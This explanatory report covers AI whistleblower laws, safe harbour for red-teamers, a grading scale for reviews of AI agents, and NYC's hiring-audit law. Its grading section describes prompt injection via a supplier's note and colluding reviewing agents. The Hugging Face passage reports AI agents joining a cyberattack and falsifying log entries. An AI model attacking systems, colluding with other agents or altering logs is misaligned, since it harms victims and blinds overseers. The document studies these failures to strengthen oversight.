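| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
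| **Company policies** | Whomever the company chooses | Whatever the policy lists | Usually managers, the legal team or a hotline | Whatever the company offers |

SB 53's most useful remedy may be a court order that temporarily blocks a dismissal. A judge can issue one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether the case would frighten other employees. Without such an order, a worker might wait years for a verdict, and her colleagues might conclude in the meantime that reporting problems is too risky.

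The fine for violating SB 53's whistleblower protections is too small to deter large developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is $10,000 per violation, while fines for breaching other parts of the Act can reach $1 million. A large developer, which by definition has revenue above $500 million a year, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so any deterrent has to come from lawsuits by employees.

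SB 53 also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the protection against retaliation requires the stricter standard of "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section.

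The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive reduces the worker's burden of proof further. She has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The law presumes that the harm was retaliation for the report, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds for its actions. Ana would not have to explain the search of 5 March. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use that channel, but European employment rules would probably not protect her from being fired.

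The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover the most people in the United States. It includes contractors, applies the same two-step burden of proof and would prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into arbitration. Workers would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if there was no decision after 180 days. Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to fast-track the whistleblower bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

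AIWI wants the federal bill to let courts block retaliation early, forbid silence agreements that discourage reports, and protect public disclosure when other routes have failed. The first change matters most, because SB 53 already provides it while the federal bill offers relief only after a worker wins their case.

Company policies can be faster and broader than any law, but the company interprets them. Transformer noted in 2025 that OpenAI's policy gave few specific guarantees, and that its reporting channels ran through the legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. Koch wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what came of them. A company that receives no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. An anonymous staff survey could help a reviewer tell which.

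### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. This works fairly well for the hiring tool, because age discrimination in hiring is illegal and an engineer who reports it to a government agency can point to a law. These laws are poorly suited to frontier AI, where a company may run a dangerous experiment that no law forbids.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly fills this gap, but its threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would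 not qualify. A cyberattack that a person directs would not qualify either, however large it is.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and written to the Attorney General in June. SB 53 covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but she would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale the law requires. She would have had a stronger claim to protection if she could show that the company was violating its own published safety framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal.

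The federal bill protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees. Employers can fairly object that AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real, and that a worker who expects a bad performance review could report a danger to gain protection. The bill limits this problem by requiring the worker's belief to be reasonable and by protecting only reports made to the authorities, Congress or people inside the company. The employer can still dismiss the worker if it proves it had a reason independent of the report.

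In the EU, the gap is narrower for the most capable general-purpose models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone who reports that a developer has ignored such a risk is also reporting a breach of the law.

### What employers can reasonably demand

AI companies have valuable secrets and adversaries who want them. A new model design can be worth billions, and a leak to a rival can't be undone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that, weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, a Saudi national was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Even Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

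Leaks can also harm oversight. If a company expects its safety researchers to leak what they learn, it will tell them less, and they will find fewer problems. A rule that protects secrets may therefore help keep these researchers informed.

These are good reasons to control who receives a secret, but they do not justify stopping employees from reporting to officials who can keep it confidential. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. A company that punishes an employee for such a report therefore cannot plausibly claim it was only protecting its designs from competitors.

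The company should write down which subjects staff may not discuss with outside reviewers and which messaging system to use. That system should keep the messages, but managers should need approval from someone outside their reporting line to read them. OpenAI's search of personal phones shows why both the record and the limit on access are necessary. With a record, OpenAI could have checked its suspicion and the researchers could have defended themselves. But if managers can read everything, employees will avoid telling reviewers anything managers would dislike.

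Before dismissing anyone who has recently reported a problem or worked with a reviewer, the company should have someone outside the employee's reporting line read the file, and it should give the employee written reasons. This takes a few days, but it would also help an employer with a good case. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI dismissed METR's contact two days after its president signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators. Written reasons would have given OpenAI a better answer to this than a general denial.

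### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Whistleblower laws rarely help people who study an AI system from outside. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers that make reports or help a government investigation. If a developer ends an evaluator's access after a critical report, the evaluator usually has only its contract to rely on. This is one reason METR worries about keeping companies' goodwill.

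Independent researchers may not have a contract. To test whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask for that help, which usually breaks the terms of service and looks the same as misuse. The developer may close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue over good-faith research that follows published rules for disclosing flaws. They would also offer a technical safe harbour, promising not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the proposal lets an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance. It also asks developers to explain suspensions and hear appeals.

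Developers have found it easier to promise researchers legal protection than protection from account suspension. Several already offered legal protection to people who report ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI extended it to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But some companies kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher with embarrassing results could not be sure of protection. Suspension is also the more common danger. A developer can close an account in seconds without going to court, and a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have nothing to publish.

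A researcher can reduce the risk by registering the study with a university beforehand, telling the developer which account will run the tests, and saving each result outside that account. An academic who tests the hiring tool with two hundred invented applications could ask the vendor in writing to leave the account open until the study ends. If the vendor refuses, the academic should report the refusal in the published paper.

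## Grading a whole oversight arrangement, with worked cases

A reviewer may be free of pressure and still rely on records that the reviewed company could have rewritten. A buyer or regulator deciding how far to trust the result needs a way to weigh these strengths and weaknesses together. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading each review from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the reviewer, how much the reviewing AI has in common with the AI under review, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

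| Grade | Reviewer | Separation between the AI systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or the AI system under review | Same model, safety filters, tools and hosting | Self-report |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different version of the model, but common tools, filters or hosting | Provider's log |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the reviewed party hires and pays | Different vendor, model and tools; at most the same cloud service | Signed log with outside witnesses |
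| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with access rights it can enforce | No common AI components, separate access to the data, and full disclosure of what each system is built from | Attested execution |

To set the grades, the reviewer lists the agents involved, with their tools and passwords, and records who pays, hosts and can instruct each side. The reviewer then compares the components of the two AI systems. If either side withholds this information, the grade for separation cannot exceed 1, because undisclosed components may be shared. A person who repeats a check by hand shares no components with the AI, so that check gets a 3. The reviewer reports all three grades in the order of the table, for example (2, 0, 1).

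Ghanem and Al-Bander set the provisional minimums for the three grades at (1, 1, 1) for low-risk systems, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk systems and (3, 2, 3) for safety-critical systems.

### Why take the lowest grade

Someone who wants an undeserved pass has to defeat only one of the three safeguards. A reviewer the company controls will approve what the company wants, a copy of the reviewed model will miss what the original missed, and altered records can support a false conclusion. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the company's own model (0) to read the agent's account of itself (0). The lowest grade, 0, describes this arrangement more accurately than the average of 1, which suggests some assurance.

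Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the main objection to the rule, which is that it compares unlike scales. Each scale only ranks arrangements from worse to better, so a 2 for the reviewer may be better or worse than a 2 for the evidence. Splitting one level of the evidence scale in two would change some overall grades even though the reviews had stayed the same.

They also compared the lowest-grade rule with alternatives, using a mathematical model of how many faults an arrangement would catch under each of the 64 possible combinations of grades. Taking the lowest grade overstated the assurance in 27% of combinations and understated it in 23%. Averaging the grades overstated it in 92%. Multiplying them overstated it in 16% and understated it in 34%. In this model, the case against averaging is strong, but the choice between the lowest grade and the product is close, and the lowest grade is easier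 to read.

The model also calculates a worst case, which is the detection rate for the type of fault a review is least likely to catch, since a deliberate cheat would choose that type. Among combinations with an overall grade of 1, this rate ranges from 0% to 52%. Readers therefore need to see all three grades, not only the overall grade, and should treat the lowest as a warning about where to look.

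### A purchasing agent under three kinds of review

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical AI agent that checks a company's purchases. It compares orders, invoices and deliveries, and flags anything that doesn't match. They consider three arrangements:

- **Self-report (0, 0, 0).** The agent writes a monthly statement about the problems it found.
- **Internal audit (1, 0, 1).** The company's audit team runs a second agent from the same model family over the provider's logs.
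- **External audit (2, 3, 3).** An outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a program of fixed rules, using attested records.

The table gives the modelled chance that each arrangement finds and reports a fault that the purchasing agent missed.

| Fault | Self-report | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent drop a warning. | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
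| A supplier's invoice arrives twice, with different payment details. | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards. | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The reviewing and reviewed agents secretly cooperate. | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages are not measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the parameters, and every figure follows from those choices by calculation.

To see where the 5.9% comes from, suppose the purchasing agent misses 100 faults. Under the model's assumptions, 90 of them have a cause that affects both agents, so the second agent misses them too. It catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average. An internal team is assumed to report only 60% of what its agent catches, which leaves 5.9. If the share of missed faults with a common cause ranges from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

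The two zeros under internal audit follow from the assumption that an ordinary log cannot reveal either fault, so they do not depend on these numbers. Even a better reviewer could not find those faults in the log.

The model leaves out whatever the human auditors find on their own, so 5.9% is not an estimate of how well internal audit works. The model also ignores false alarms. The external audit's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the fixed rules don't help with hidden instructions or secret cooperation.

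An outside firm that uses the company's own model family (2, 0, 2) has a worst case of 8.9%, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with a different model, fixed rules and attested records (1, 3, 3). This suggests that a company with a limited budget should improve its evidence and change the reviewing model before it pays for an outside firm.

But that advice assumes that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds even though the company pays it, which may be far too generous. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid by the plants reported only about one in eight of the particulate readings above the legal limit. If outside AI auditors were equally reluctant, the external audit's 77.3% would fall to about 10%, and who pays the auditor would matter as much as the technology.

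### The Hugging Face investigation

The grades below apply Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander did not grade it themselves and might have scored it differently.

| | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 2 | The investigators came from outside OpenAI and METR took no fee, but they had no right of access that they could enforce. |
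| Separation between the AI systems | 0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, had also taken part in the attack. |
| Evidence | 1 | The records were OpenAI's own logs, and agents had falsified some entries. |

The grade for separation is debatable. Most of the attacking agents ran on a different OpenAI model, which might justify a 1. It could not justify more, because OpenAI had details of that model's training removed from the report.

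The investigation's overall grade is 0, no higher than that of an agent's report on itself, even though it found a great deal. Wijk and colleagues documented more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and traced how about 700 agents came to join the attack. They also discovered that some agents had risked their own tasks by running experiments so that the group could learn from the result.

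A low grade means that the reviewers could easily have missed something or been misled. It leaves less assurance that nothing else happened, but it does not invalidate what they found. To invent the attack, someone would have had to fabricate tens of thousands of messages and matching transcripts, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to fabricate evidence against itself. Hugging Face also provided some outside confirmation when it reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, which is when the transcripts show the agents losing access.

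The grade matters much more for negative findings. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents had succeeded in erasing earlier entries, and attributed all or nearly all of the attack to two models. A missing record or a blind spot in GPT-5.6 Sol could make either conclusion wrong.

A company can improve some of these grades after an incident but not others. OpenAI could still let someone reread the transcripts with another vendor's model, but it cannot go back and give outside witnesses fingerprints of logs from July. A company that wants this better evidence has to arrange for it before anything goes wrong.

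The three grades also leave out who controls the resources a review depends on. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what an evaluation tests and controlling its computers, data, funding and access to models. The Hugging Face investigators had some influence over the questions, but OpenAI controlled the records, the premises and the computing. OpenAI raised their limit for the analysis model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which helped them greatly, but it could have refused. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources were at most partly independent.

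### New York City's law on hiring tools

A grade covers only reviews that somebody has carried out. Missing reviews are the main problem with Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software for hiring or promotion must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software.

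The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the law's definition of independence covers nothing else. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, which earns a 2. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules mostly let auditors decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect. An audit may exclude some periods of past data if it discloses this. An audit based on a company's ordinary records would earn a 1 for evidence.

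The audit calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In the running example, the ratio for applicants over fifty is 0.4 (12% divided by 30%). But the law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so a compliant audit could leave out this gap. Even if an audit reveals a gap, the employer doesn't have to act on it, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

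### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates or were prominent internship providers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began.

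| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

We cannot conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, because some did not use a hiring tool, and others may have hidden the audit deep in their websites or sent notices by email. A follow-up survey found two audits that the students had missed.

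The larger problem is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their recruiters' work. Of the 26 firms that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check such answers and have no formal way under the law to challenge them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

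The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ in shops or warehouses. The study is also three years old. But even with a larger or newer sample, researchers still would not know how many employers the law covers.

The audits that employers did publish were nearly all favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues think the fairness of the tools is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They cite interviews in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in their pilot research had taken its audit down before the main study began. An archived copy contained ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

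Employers had a clear motive to suppress bad results, though this evidence does not prove that they did. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer's lawyer might reasonably advise that breaking the disclosure law is the cheaper risk.

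### How the city enforced the law

That calculation also depends on the chance of getting caught, which was small. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review judged the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

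The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible, relied on complaints. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

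These weaknesses multiply, so if a quarter of complaints reach the department and its staff recognise one problem in 17, about 1.5% of complaints about real problems would succeed (0.25 × 1/17). This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different exercises and some of the 17 problems might not be real, but it shows why repairing the hotline alone would achieve little. The figure is also optimistic because it assumes the applicant has noticed the problem. An applicant who never learns that a tool scored her has no reason to call. Even the Cornell students, who had training and knew what to look for, usually found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages.

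### What the city has changed

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stronger enforcement as a result, though DCI sells bias audits and so would benefit from it.

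WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 and previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before an October City Council hearing on AI. His priorities include pricing and subscriptions as well as algorithmic decisions, so the extra staff will not all work on hiring tools.

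New York State also amended its discrimination law in December 2025 to make explicit that an employer can be liable for a practice with a discriminatory effect even if it did not intend to discriminate. This gives employers a stronger reason to avoid unfair tools, but it may also give them a stronger reason not to publish an unfavourable audit, since a rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence.

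The demonstrations could help with employers' discretion more than the department's other promises, because staff could see how much weight recruiters give to a score. But the department first has to know which employers to visit. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of what it uses and, if it claims the law does not apply, why. Researchers could then count the employers that claim exemption, and the department could check a random sample of their reasons.
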